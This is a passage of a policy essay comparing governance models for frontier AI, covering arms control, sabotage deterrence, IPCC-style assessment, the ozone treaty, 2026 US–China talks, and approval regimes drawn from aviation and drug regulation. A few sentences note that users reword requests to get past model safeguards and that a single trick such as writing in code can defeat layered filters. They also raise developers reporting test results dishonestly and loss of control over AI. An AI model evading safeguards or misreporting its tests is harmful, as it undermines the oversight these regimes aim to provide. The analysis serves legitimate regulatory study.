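The two countries may already have part of that foundation. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers, James Fearon argues that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people, would not let a country safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival. The attacker could not rehearse the strike, and submarines, decoys and simple backups would give it too many ways to fail. If he is right, losing the race would be bad but survivable, which makes restraint less risky. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that states act on what their leaders believe. A government that expected its rival to use AI to disarm it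 might attack first, even if it was wrong.

### When rivals can accept inspection

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, offer a more technical explanation of why some weapons are easier to limit than others. Rivals need to be able to tell permitted items from forbidden ones, and they need inspections that don't reveal too much about everything else. Nuclear technology met the second condition because it occupied a small, separate part of the economy, so an inspector could walk through a power station and learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

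AI meets neither condition well, so Vaynman and Volpe put it in the "dead zone" for arms control. The same model can plan deliveries for a shop or supplies for an army. To tell which use a state intends, an inspector might need to see the software, the training data and how the state uses the system, which could reveal military weaknesses and trade secrets. They conclude that the idea of an IAEA for the underlying models is fundamentally flawed. Baker's proposed chip logs are meant to avoid this problem, but they would verify the size of a training run, not whether an army planned to use the resulting model.

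The line between military and civilian technology depends partly on policy. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put missiles in hardened underground silos to survive an attack, and left space rockets on open launch pads. Vaynman and Volpe point out that these choices made the two easy to tell apart, although the superpowers made them for other reasons.

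They want governments and companies to create a similar difference in AI. A "cartel" of leading states and firms would require military AI to carry digital watermarks, run on separate hardware or meet special standards for explaining its decisions. Members would make these rules a condition of sharing military AI with allies. Companies might join to keep access to government contracts and foreign markets. The cartel would resemble the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict nuclear exports to non-members.

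I doubt the watermark would do much on its own. — 

A mark can prove that a system is military, but a state that wanted to cheat would leave it off, so an unmarked system isn't necessarily civilian. Separate hardware is harder to fake. Vaynman and Volpe also acknowledge that their scheme works only if a cheating state could neither keep a secret lead for long nor gain much from it. The scheme is therefore weakest in the case that worries people most, in which the first country to build AGI gains a decisive advantage.

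### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, proposed by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is meant to restrain the AI race between states without a treaty. If one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would first spy on its projects and covertly interfere with them, then launch cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb its data centres. Its advantage is that states already spy on one another and need no permission to start.

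Under mutual assured destruction, a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which it can hardly miss. Under the AI version, a state has to strike first, based on a guess about what its rival is about to build. There may be no obvious moment when an ordinary training run becomes a bid for dominance, so the state could start a needless conflict by attacking too early or fail by attacking too late.

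Sabotage may also fail to delay the project much. If an attacker destroyed nine-tenths of OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents, the rest could still finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 17 days, under the assumptions used earlier for chip inspections. A bid for superintelligence would probably need far more computing, so the attacker would have more time. The Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and later enriched more uranium than before.

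Mueller's paper raises the further difficulty that, with AI, governments might have to keep themselves vulnerable to sabotage on purpose. The superpowers could not avoid being vulnerable to each other, because a few nuclear warheads do enormous damage and missile defence is hard. Private companies own most American data centres, and those companies have good reasons to protect them from thieves and terrorists as well as from China. Covert attacks are also hard to trace, so a state might blame its rival for an accidental fire. The threat of sabotage could give governments a reason to negotiate, but it looks too unreliable to replace an agreement.

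### How the IPCC reaches agreement

The IPCC's reports go through several stages:

1. Experts draft an outline, and member governments approve it.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by governments chooses among them. For the sixth assessment it selected 721 people from 2,858 nominees.
3. The authors, whom the IPCC does not pay, assess published research. They use fixed terms for uncertainty, so "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%.
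4. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. The sixth assessment's volume on physical science drew about 78,000 comments. Authors have to answer each one, and separate review editors check that they do.
5. Governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. Authors can refuse wording that contradicts the underlying chapters, which governments accept as a whole without rewriting.

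The last stage is slow and sometimes removes useful information from the summary. In 2014 governments cut figures that grouped countries' emissions by income and could have affected arguments over who should pay. But the stage also produces something close to the common knowledge in RAND's model. Because every government has agreed to the same sentences in front of the others, each finds it harder to say later that the science is a foreign invention.

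A government that approves the findings of a climate assessment can still avoid acting on them. Negotiations take place separately, under the UN's climate convention, so that scientists don't have to defend a political deal. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the climate talks in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report and would agree only to note it.

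### What governments did with the facts

Several IPCC reports came shortly before major treaties. The first appeared in 1990, and governments adopted the climate convention in 1992. The second, in 1995, found a "discernible human influence" on the climate, and the Kyoto Protocol followed in 1997 with binding targets for rich countries. The fifth was complete in 2014, a year before the Paris Agreement, under which each country sets its own target.

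Emissions still rose, from about 23 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry in 1990 to about 38 billion in 2025. Disagreement about the science was only part of the reason. Before Kyoto, the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any treaty that exempted developing countries from emissions limits or would seriously harm the American economy. The Senate objected to how the costs would be shared, and a clearer report on warming could not have resolved that objection. In January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave both the climate convention and the IPCC.

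The assessments still appear to have helped. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the UN Environment Programme projected 3–3.5°C of warming this century. It now projects about 2.8°C under current policies. Cheaper solar power and batteries account for much of the improvement, though governments subsidised both partly because of what climate scientists had told them. The assessments seem to have made action easier to justify, but they didn't make it cheap enough for governments to act quickly.

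The ozone treaty had a much better result with less settled science. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which would cut the main CFCs by half. Scientists did not establish that CFCs caused the hole until the following months, and governments then tightened the cuts to a complete phase-out.

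The economics of the Montreal Protocol were unusually favourable. A handful of companies made most CFCs, with DuPont making about a quarter, and they expected to sell the substitutes. American officials estimated that the health benefits to the United States would far exceed the costs. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, gave poorer countries an extra ten years to comply and, from 1990, paid for their switch to substitutes. Every country in the world eventually joined, and they have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls.

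The ozone case suggests that states can act before they fully agree on the facts. They agreed on enough to justify a first step and included a process for revising it as scientists learned more. A few companies dominate frontier AI, as a few dominated CFC production, which supports the comparison. But a CFC maker could sell another coolant to the same customers, while an AI company has no obvious substitute for the most capable model. The nearest equivalent would be narrower systems that do the profitable work without the dangerous capabilities, and a treaty would be easier to negotiate if companies could show that these systems sell.

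### Speed, membership and who has the data

Neither precedent is fast, except after a disaster.

| Starting point | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Bombing of Hiroshima, 1945 | IAEA founded, 1957 | 12 years |
| Bombing of Hiroshima, 1945 | Non-Proliferation Treaty in force, 1970 | 25 years |
| Warning about CFCs, 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 years |
| IPCC founded, 1988 | Climate convention, 1992 | 4 years |
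| IPCC founded, 1988 | Paris Agreement, 2015 | 27 years |
| Chernobyl accident, April 1986 | Treaty on reporting nuclear accidents, September 1986 | 5 months |

At the rate Ho and colleagues cite, the computing cost of a given level of AI performance would fall about a thousandfold during a six-year IPCC cycle. A panel on AI could keep the IPCC's review stages but would have to apply them to short reports on single questions.

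Arms control has an advantage here because it needs fewer participants. Two governments negotiated the missile limits of 1972, whereas nearly 200 have to accept an IPCC summary. AI computing power is concentrated enough that a small negotiation could cover most of it. Large gatherings have done less well. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) predicted that February's summit in New Delhi, where officials expected a quarter of a million people, would be too crowded to produce a meaningful agreement. But those left out of a small group may see it as a club protecting its own lead, a complaint that countries without nuclear weapons have made for decades. The ozone negotiators started with a limited group and then made it worthwhile for others to join, which seems a better pattern for AI than either a closed group or a very large one.

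Data on AI is harder to get than data in any of these cases. Climate scientists rely largely on public weather stations, ships and satellites. In the missile talks, Soviet negotiators relied on American figures for Soviet weapons because the Soviet military would not release its own, and each side could count the other's launchers by satellite. Scientists could detect even cheating on CFCs by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC. They later traced much of it to eastern China and saw emissions fall again after the authorities there cracked down.

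Frontier AI developers hold most of the evidence about their models. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, write that regulators mostly lack the computers and staff to test models independently, and rely on what companies report or choose to let them see. They estimate that Britain's AI institute, one of the better-funded public testers, started with less money for two years (£100 million) than major laboratories spend in a week. An assessment panel without access to unreleased models would review out-of-date evidence. CFC makers set a modest precedent for getting around secrecy by giving their production figures to an independent accountant, who published totals without revealing any one company's output. AI developers could report their compute this way, although results from tests for dangerous capabilities are harder to add up.

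Who benefits from delay also differs from case to case. Oil exporters gain when the IPCC works slowly, and several governments have opposed finishing its seventh assessment in time for the next global review of climate targets in 2028. In 1946 delay helped the Soviet Union, which was building a bomb. In AI, a country that expects to extend its lead gains by putting off talks, while a country that is catching up gains from any rule that slows the leader. If both expect to be ahead next year, neither will want to sign this year. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missiles when they were close to parity and neither expected to pull far ahead cheaply.

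### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think these obstacles are too large for ordinary diplomacy. The United States has little reason to bind its own industry, and China can't accept inspectors who need access to confidential weights and training methods. Governments also increasingly disagree about basic facts. In their view, rapid progress may become possible only when a disaster makes inaction too damaging. Their examples include AI failures that freeze financial markets, misuse of autonomous weapons and loss of control over an AI system.

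The precedents in a Chatham House study include Chernobyl, which led to binding agreements that Cold War tensions had blocked, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to the Financial Stability Board and tougher capital rules for banks. Chatham House doesn't want a crisis, and stresses that a bad one can lead to bad rules. In a later chapter, it argues that crises tend to put existing mechanisms into use more often than they create new ones. Chernobyl fits this well, because the IAEA had published guidelines on reporting accidents and on emergency help before the explosion, and negotiators turned them into treaties within five months.

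Hiroshima is a serious counterexample, because it was about as visible as a disaster can be and the great powers still failed to agree. Röhrlich calls it too simple to say that the shock convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and notes that several people involved thought they couldn't stop it. The difference may be that Chernobyl was an accident. Reporting accidents was a small sacrifice for the superpowers, whereas giving up the bomb would have been a large one. An AI accident might therefore lead quickly to a reporting system but do almost nothing to bring about limits on development. If the first AI disaster were an attack, or if each side blamed the other, it could make the race worse.

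Wilkinson and colleagues sensibly recommend that governments draft agreements in advance, set the conditions that would trigger emergency powers, and build private channels between officials and between experts. These steps would be useful even without a crisis. However, politicians could use the prospect of a future disaster as a reason to put off work they could do now.

### American and Chinese talks in 2026

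The United States and China have begun with the kind of channel that Wilkinson and colleagues recommend. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed an alert system for AI incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The proposal left out American controls on chip exports. At a summit in Washington later that week, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create the channel and to hold a regular dialogue. The two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), were nearly identical, except that the White House called it a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese government called it a dialogue on AI. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on communication between their armed forces in a crisis, according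 to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Some of the agenda resembles a small, private version of climate assessment. On 10 November Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That could bring their estimates of the risk closer together. The alert system is more like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline doesn't limit any weapon, but it makes a government less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that, a week after Bessent's speech, the public still had no information about who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert.

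The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Ng (2026) wrote in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement goes further than a 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also very hard to check, because an inspector can't tell from the outside whether an officer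 considered an AI's recommendation or simply approved it.

### Evidence that would favour each template

Knowing what the two governments already believe would help a great deal. American and Chinese specialists could run the same tests on the same models, for example to see whether a model helps an untrained person grow a dangerous virus, and record their risk estimates before and after. If their estimates started far apart and moved closer together, that would be good evidence for a climate-style panel. If the specialists agreed from the start and their governments kept racing, another report would add little, and negotiators should concentrate on assurance.

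Arms control would look more promising if engineers could show, in a trial at a working data centre, that foreign inspectors can confirm the size of a training run without learning anything else of value. Both governments would also have to be willing to discuss chips, which they have so far kept separate from the safety talks. A failed trial would suggest that Vaynman and Volpe are right about the dead zone and that any early agreement should cover things states can observe without inspectors.

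The incident channel could provide the first real evidence that a government is willing to give up some secrecy for shared safety, as inspections require on a much larger scale. Reporting an accident that its rival would never have discovered would show that willingness. A lack of reports would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that nothing had gone wrong.

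## Letting products onto the market: aviation certification, drug approval or the open internet

Even if rival governments agreed on limits, each would have to decide which AI products companies may sell in its own market. In September 2026, 21 countries called for mandatory testing before release, using drug approval as their model. Aviation is the other common precedent for requiring approval in advance, and the internet is the main precedent for allowing products onto the market without it.

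### How an airliner gets its certificate

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new aircraft designs through type certification. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) uses this process as the template for approving frontier AI.

1. The manufacturer brings a design to the FAA and applies for a certificate.
2. The two sides agree on a certification basis, which is the list of requirements the design has to meet. If the aircraft has a feature that existing rules don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it.
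3. The manufacturer plans how to show that the design meets each requirement, by calculation, ground test or flight test.
4. It carries out the plan, for example by loading the structure to its limits and flying prototypes in extreme weather.
5. If the FAA finds that the evidence covers every requirement, it certifies the design. The factory and each finished aircraft need certificates of their own.
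6. Significant changes to the design need approval too. The FAA can also order repairs or ground a fleet.

Aviation regulators require any failure that would destroy the aircraft to be "extremely improbable", which means an average of no more than about one in a billion flight hours, according to Sofema Aviation (2024), a training company. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, accident records suggested that faults in aircraft systems caused about four accidents in every 10 million hours, and regulators wanted fewer than one. They assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could be fatal and divided the allowance among them, which gave the limit of one in a billion for each kind of failure.

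Under the FAA's 1988 guidance, *AC 25.1309-1A*, which the agency has since replaced, no single failure should prevent a safe flight and landing, however unlikely that failure was. Designers also had to assume further failures on the same flight, unless the combination was extremely improbable.

When an aircraft crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board, which is separate from the FAA, investigates the cause and recommends changes. Pilots can also report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA. *Certified Safe* points out that US commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. A collision with an army helicopter over Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, but the airliner's design was not at fault. Achieving this record took decades of learning from fatal crashes, which is a poor way to learn about a technology that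 might cause a catastrophe.

Internationally, ICAO's audits are effective because countries with large markets back them. Trager and colleagues describe how the FAA can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if that country's oversight falls short. From 2021 to 2023, the FAA did not let Mexican airlines add American routes because of weaknesses in Mexico's oversight. China and the European Union have similar policies. Schiff (2026) notes in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance* that enforcement still varies between countries, partly because poorer ones have fewer resources.

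### The 737 MAX and the limits of delegation

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. They know the design well, but the manufacturer pays them. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019, showed how badly this arrangement can fail.

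On both flights, false readings from a single sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. Boeing had not classed this failure as catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. The US House transport committee's 2020 investigation found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator, and that Boeing did not tell the FAA. Boeing had also made MCAS about four times as powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. In an internal survey of the Boeing employees who carried out checks on the FAA's behalf, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure.

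After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, FAA staff estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the plane. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the United States followed two days later.

The FAA had full legal power to refuse the aircraft, but it depended on Boeing for the information it needed to use that power. This was not quite industry self-regulation, although Kattel (2019), in *Do coders need a code of conduct?*, saw the crashes as a warning about it. Trager and colleagues observe that a small number of private organisations hold most of the expertise needed to write AI standards, so an AI regulator could easily end up depending on industry in the same way.

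### How a drug gets approved

The FDA, the US drug regulator, relies on experiments because nobody can calculate everything a new drug will do to a patient. Engineers, by contrast, can calculate how far a wing will bend.

1. The company tests the compound in laboratories and on animals to find toxic effects and a plausible dose.
2. In phase 1, between 20 and 100 people take the drug, mainly to check that it is safe.
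3. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take it, and researchers look for signs that it works.
4. In phase 3, usually between 300 and 3,000 patients take part. Researchers typically assign them at random to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment.
5. The company submits its results, and FDA reviewers spend six to ten months deciding whether the benefits outweigh the risks for a particular disease.
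6. After approval, the company has to report side effects. The FDA also searches electronic health records for signs of harm.

The FDA and the company agree on end points, the results that will count as success. Some end points are surrogates, such as a smaller tumour, which researchers can measure sooner than survival. Surrogates can be misleading. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to prevent deaths. A large trial found in 1989 that patients on two of these drugs died at more than twice the rate of patients on a placebo. A model's score on a safety benchmark is also a surrogate for what people care about, which is harm in real use.

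The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that the FDA's power to refuse drugs has not only kept bad ones off the market but also improved knowledge of how drugs work. Drawing on legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's work, it says that people knew little about this until companies had to produce evidence to sell their drugs. The FDA also publishes its own analysis, which sometimes contradicts the company's. Most drug makers return to the agency with new products, so a company that hides a problem risks its next application.

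The FDA has much less influence once a drug is on sale. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. An FDA scientist and colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Doctors and insurers provide some protection because they can refuse to prescribe or pay for a drug they distrust. The AI Now Institute finds that few people are in a similar position with AI.

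### How the internet did without approval

The internet route has no approval stage, so people harmed by a product have to rely mainly on the courts. In the United States, Congress limited this recourse in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. A New York court had ruled the year before that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it moderated its message boards. Section 230 let platforms remove some posts without becoming responsible for the rest. It has exceptions for federal crimes and copyright, and Congress added one for sex trafficking in 2018. In 1997 a federal appeals court interpreted the protection broadly, ruling that Kenneth Zeran could not sue AOL over a user's posts even though he had told the company about them. The posts were fake advertisements for offensive T-shirts about the Oklahoma City bombing. They included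 Zeran's phone number, and strangers called to threaten him.

Email is a good example of what voluntary standards can and can't do. The 1982 standard for sending email had no reliable way to check who a message was from. People around the world adopted it anyway, and spam and fraud spread too. Engineers later published ways to verify senders, but many senders ignored them. In 2024 Google and Yahoo, which had enough market power to do so, began to require them from anyone sending bulk mail to their users. A regulator might have required verification decades earlier, although in 1982 it would probably not have foreseen the problem.

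### Burden of proof and the two kinds of mistake

| | Aviation | Drugs | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to prove what | The manufacturer, that the design meets agreed requirements | The company, that the drug is safe enough and works | The injured person, that someone is liable for the harm |
| Main evidence | Calculations, component tests and flight tests | Trials on patients | Complaints and incidents after release |
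| Mistake the system tries hardest to avoid | Wrong approval | Wrong approval, with faster routes for serious diseases | Wrong delay |
| Changes after release | Significant ones need approval | The substance stays the same, but doctors may use it for other diseases | Companies can change products daily |

A regulator can err by approving a dangerous product or by delaying a good one. Officials have a reason to be too cautious, because people harmed by a dangerous drug can appear before Congress, while people who died waiting for a good one are harder to identify. Patients can change this incentive by organising. In October 1988, AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to treatments, and in 1992 the agency created an accelerated approval route that relies on surrogate end points.

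Testing products before release is worthwhile if, on average, it prevents more harm than the benefit lost through delay. Let q be the chance that a product is dangerous, H the harm it would do, D the benefit people lose while a safe product waits, and s the fraction of dangerous products that tests catch. Testing is worthwhile when q × s × H is greater than (1 − q) × D. Suppose 1% of products are dangerous and people lose 100 units of benefit while a safe product waits. With perfect tests, testing is worthwhile if a dangerous product would do more than 9,900 units of harm. If the tests catch only one dangerous product in ten, the harm has to exceed 99,000 units.

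The case for requiring approval is weaker when tests are poor and stronger when a product could do enormous harm. It also matters whether a product can be recalled, because a recall limits the harm. The FAA can ground every aircraft of one type within hours, as it did with many 737-9s in January 2024 after a panel blew out of one in flight. An AI company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall open weights that people have already downloaded.

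Approval is also harder to apply to something that keeps changing. AI companies update their models, and their customers train them further or connect them to new tools. The FDA partly addresses this problem for AI in medical devices by letting manufacturers get a plan for future updates approved in advance. This works when the company can describe the changes it expects to make. It would be less useful for a general-purpose model, because an update meant to improve its coding ability might also make it better at breaking into computers.

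### The rule of three

Testing a finished product can't establish the very low failure rates that aviation requires. If a product fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So testers need about 3/p trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

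| Claim to demonstrate | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| A side effect in fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients | 3,000 patients |
| A dangerous answer in fewer than 1 in a million conversations | 3 million conversations |
| Fewer than one accident from aircraft systems in 10 million hours | 30 million flight hours |
| Fewer than one catastrophic failure of a particular kind in a billion hours | 3 billion flight hours |

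A hundred aircraft flying day and night would take about 3,400 years to complete the last test in the table. Drug trials are only about as large as the tests near the top, so rare side effects often appear only after approval.

Aircraft manufacturers get around the problem by testing components and calculating the reliability of the whole system from the results. Suppose an aircraft can fly safely with either of two control systems, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Showing that each system is this reliable takes 300,000 hours without a failure, which a manufacturer can gather on test rigs and from earlier aircraft.

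The calculation is valid only if the failures are independent. In 1989 an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 burst, and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems. The aircraft crash-landed in Iowa, killing 112 people. Safety engineers now look for single events that could cause several failures, but they can still miss some.

Aviation regulators require developers to trace critical code to written requirements and to test the decisions in it. They don't ask for a failure rate, because software doesn't wear out. Tracing and testing code this way doesn't work for a large AI model, because the model's behaviour emerges from training. A regulator cannot analyse that behaviour directly or check it against a specification in the usual way (Judge, Nitzberg and Russell, 2025, *When code isn't law*).

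Testing the whole model can miss many dangerous answers. Suppose a chatbot gives none in 3 million test conversations. If people have a billion conversations with it a day, it could still give almost 1,000 dangerous answers a day. This estimate holds only if real users behave like the testers. A person who wants help with a weapon will keep rewording the request until something works, and can then post the successful wording online. *Certified Safe* noted in 2024 that new ways around models' safeguards were appearing every month.

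An AI developer could try to copy aviation's backup systems by training a model to refuse harmful requests and adding one filter for questions and another for answers. If each safeguard missed one harmful request in 1,000, all three would miss the same request only one time in a billion, provided they failed independently. But an attacker looks for a single trick, such as writing in code, that defeats all three. The safety cases that AI companies have begun to write have the same problem if they treat safeguards as independent. Aviation's one-in-a-billion target does not cover hijackers either. Airports and airlines deal with them through passenger screening and locked cockpit doors, which suggests that AI companies also need to check users and watch for attacks after release.

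### Waymo's miles

Driverless cars are an easier case because people can measure their safety by counting crashes. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). If human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over that distance, Waymo had about 180. Chance might change that count by about 30, far too little to explain the difference.

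The evidence is weaker for deaths, which are much rarer. American roads see roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet needs about 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower, and Waymo, at 270 million, has only just passed that distance. If there has been one death, the fleet needs about 400 million miles. Waymo also updates its software, so some of its miles are evidence about older versions.

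A driverless car system can perform well on average and still fail in particular conditions. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept operating on city streets, where it was providing more than half a million rides a week.

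California could narrow the permit because freeways are easy to separate from other roads. A regulator could similarly bar a chatbot from giving medical advice, but would find it much harder to define and block every request that might help someone make a weapon. General-purpose models also have no unit like the mile driven for comparing them with people, since an hour spent correcting grammar and an hour spent on virology carry very different risks. Some users also deliberately try to make a model do harm, whereas most people who share the road with Waymo are not trying to make its cars crash.

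### Applying approval to frontier AI

*Certified Safe* would require approval for any model above a high compute threshold. The developer would need permission before training, partly because someone could steal a dangerous model before its release. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on a certification basis and a set of experiments. If the finished model passed, the regulator would set conditions for its use. Frontier models resemble aircraft in some ways. Both involve a costly prototype, and few enough new ones appear each year that a regulator could examine each one closely.

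The certification basis is the weakest part of the plan. The FAA's requirements reflect a century of flying, but AI regulators would have to decide which dangers to list and invent experiments to test for them. Salvador acknowledges both problems. A developer might also use a model internally before anyone approves it, or report its test results dishonestly.

Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a history of the FDA's power, and Carson Ezell argue in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that a simple version of approval would fit frontier AI badly. The regulator would struggle to define the product, and the harms are so uncertain that nobody can attach reliable probabilities to them. Harm may also spread from one system to others, and several companies may share responsibility for a model between its development and its use. These problems are easier to handle for a drug, which has a fixed composition and a named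 manufacturer.

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval, but they suggest learning from other kinds of AI regulation and improving the tests. That approach is sensible, though it could take too long if the first serious failure is a catastrophe. The FDA's history offers some support for starting earlier with a limited system. The 1938 law gave the agency only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962. If regulators had waited for modern trial methods, they would have lacked the evidence that the early system produced.

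AI Now Institute avoids part of the problem by proposing that regulators approve products rather than models. A regulator can test a medical chatbot against its maker's claim that it helps doctors find more cancers, but the makers of general-purpose models often make no such specific claim. The institute also wants regulators to ask whether AI products work at all, since weighing benefits against harms requires evidence of the benefits. It also distinguishes between the organisation that buys an AI system and the people it affects. An employer may be satisfied with a hiring tool that wrongly rejects good applicants, who may never learn that it was used on them.

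This seems the best use of the drug precedent. However, product approval would not cover a model that a thief copied or that a company used only internally. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) argues more broadly from the FDA's example that oversight should start before a product is designed and continue with monitoring after its release. For the underlying models, the AI Now Institute looks to financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, and wants developers at minimum to document their models and training data.

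Judge and colleagues would keep an expert agency but change what it requires. They want licensing, disclosure of training data, the ability to intervene quickly, and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification. They also favour research into provably safe AI designs, while regulators contain the risks of today's opaque models. A proof would solve the sampling problem because it covers every case that the specification describes. Writing the specification is the hard part. Engineers can state exactly what a collision-avoidance system must do, but whether an AI model's answer helps someone build a weapon depends on what that person already knows and intends.

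### Who should do the testing

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine American auditing regimes to see when governments do the auditing themselves. They scored each industry on how much it could harm outsiders, how uncertain its risks are, how much it costs to check companies' claims and how sensitive the information is. Public bodies did more of the auditing where these scores were high, as in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. Private auditors did more of it for radio devices and company accounts, where there are many audits and the dangers are smaller.

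On this basis, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most sensitive tests of AI models, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings. Under public supervision, private firms could audit companies' management and security and run simpler tests that need only a model's answers. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for this.

Stein and colleagues compared what governments do but did not measure whether it works. Some of their measures are also rough. For example, they estimated how uncertain an industry's risks are partly from the length of its technical standards. Aviation is among their examples of heavy public involvement, yet the FAA had left much of the evidence on the 737 MAX to Boeing. A division of work that seems sound can still leave the public body unable to check the evidence it receives.

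An experiment in Gujarat, India, gives better evidence on private auditors. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. For a random group of factories, Duflo and colleagues (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013) assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then cut their pollution. AI regulators could copy this arrangement cheaply, which would remove one reason for auditors to please the company they audit. The auditors would still need the skills to test a frontier model.

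Trager and colleagues propose adding an international body to certify governments' oversight of AI, as ICAO does for aviation. The 737 MAX is a difficult case for this scheme because the FAA, which approved the aircraft, was one of the most respected regulators in the world. Other countries had largely accepted its judgement of the MAX, and an international audit would probably have passed the FAA too. It helped in 2019 that foreign regulators could still ground the MAX without American permission. Governments would need the same right over AI models, although a foreign model is harder to keep out than an aircraft.

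### Releasing first

The best argument for permissionless innovation is that people discover many of a general-purpose technology's uses, and many of its faults, only by using it. A regulator that requires evidence of safety and usefulness before release may therefore be asking for evidence that only release can produce. Wikipedia, for example, launched in 2001 without anyone having to persuade an official that an encyclopedia anyone could edit would be reliable. If a trial had been required, it would have been hard to say what it should measure.

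Approval can also protect large companies from competition. *Certified Safe* accepts that smaller developers may need subsidies to comply, and AI Now Institute says the FDA's rules have hindered competition between drug companies. AI Now Institute also quotes two critics of licensing, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who call an FDA for algorithms part of "a dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". AEI's *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* favours soft law, meaning informal, voluntary arrangements that are quick to revise. It argues that Congress and the agencies are too overwhelmed to keep up, and that the constitutional protection of free speech limits formal regulation of information technology.

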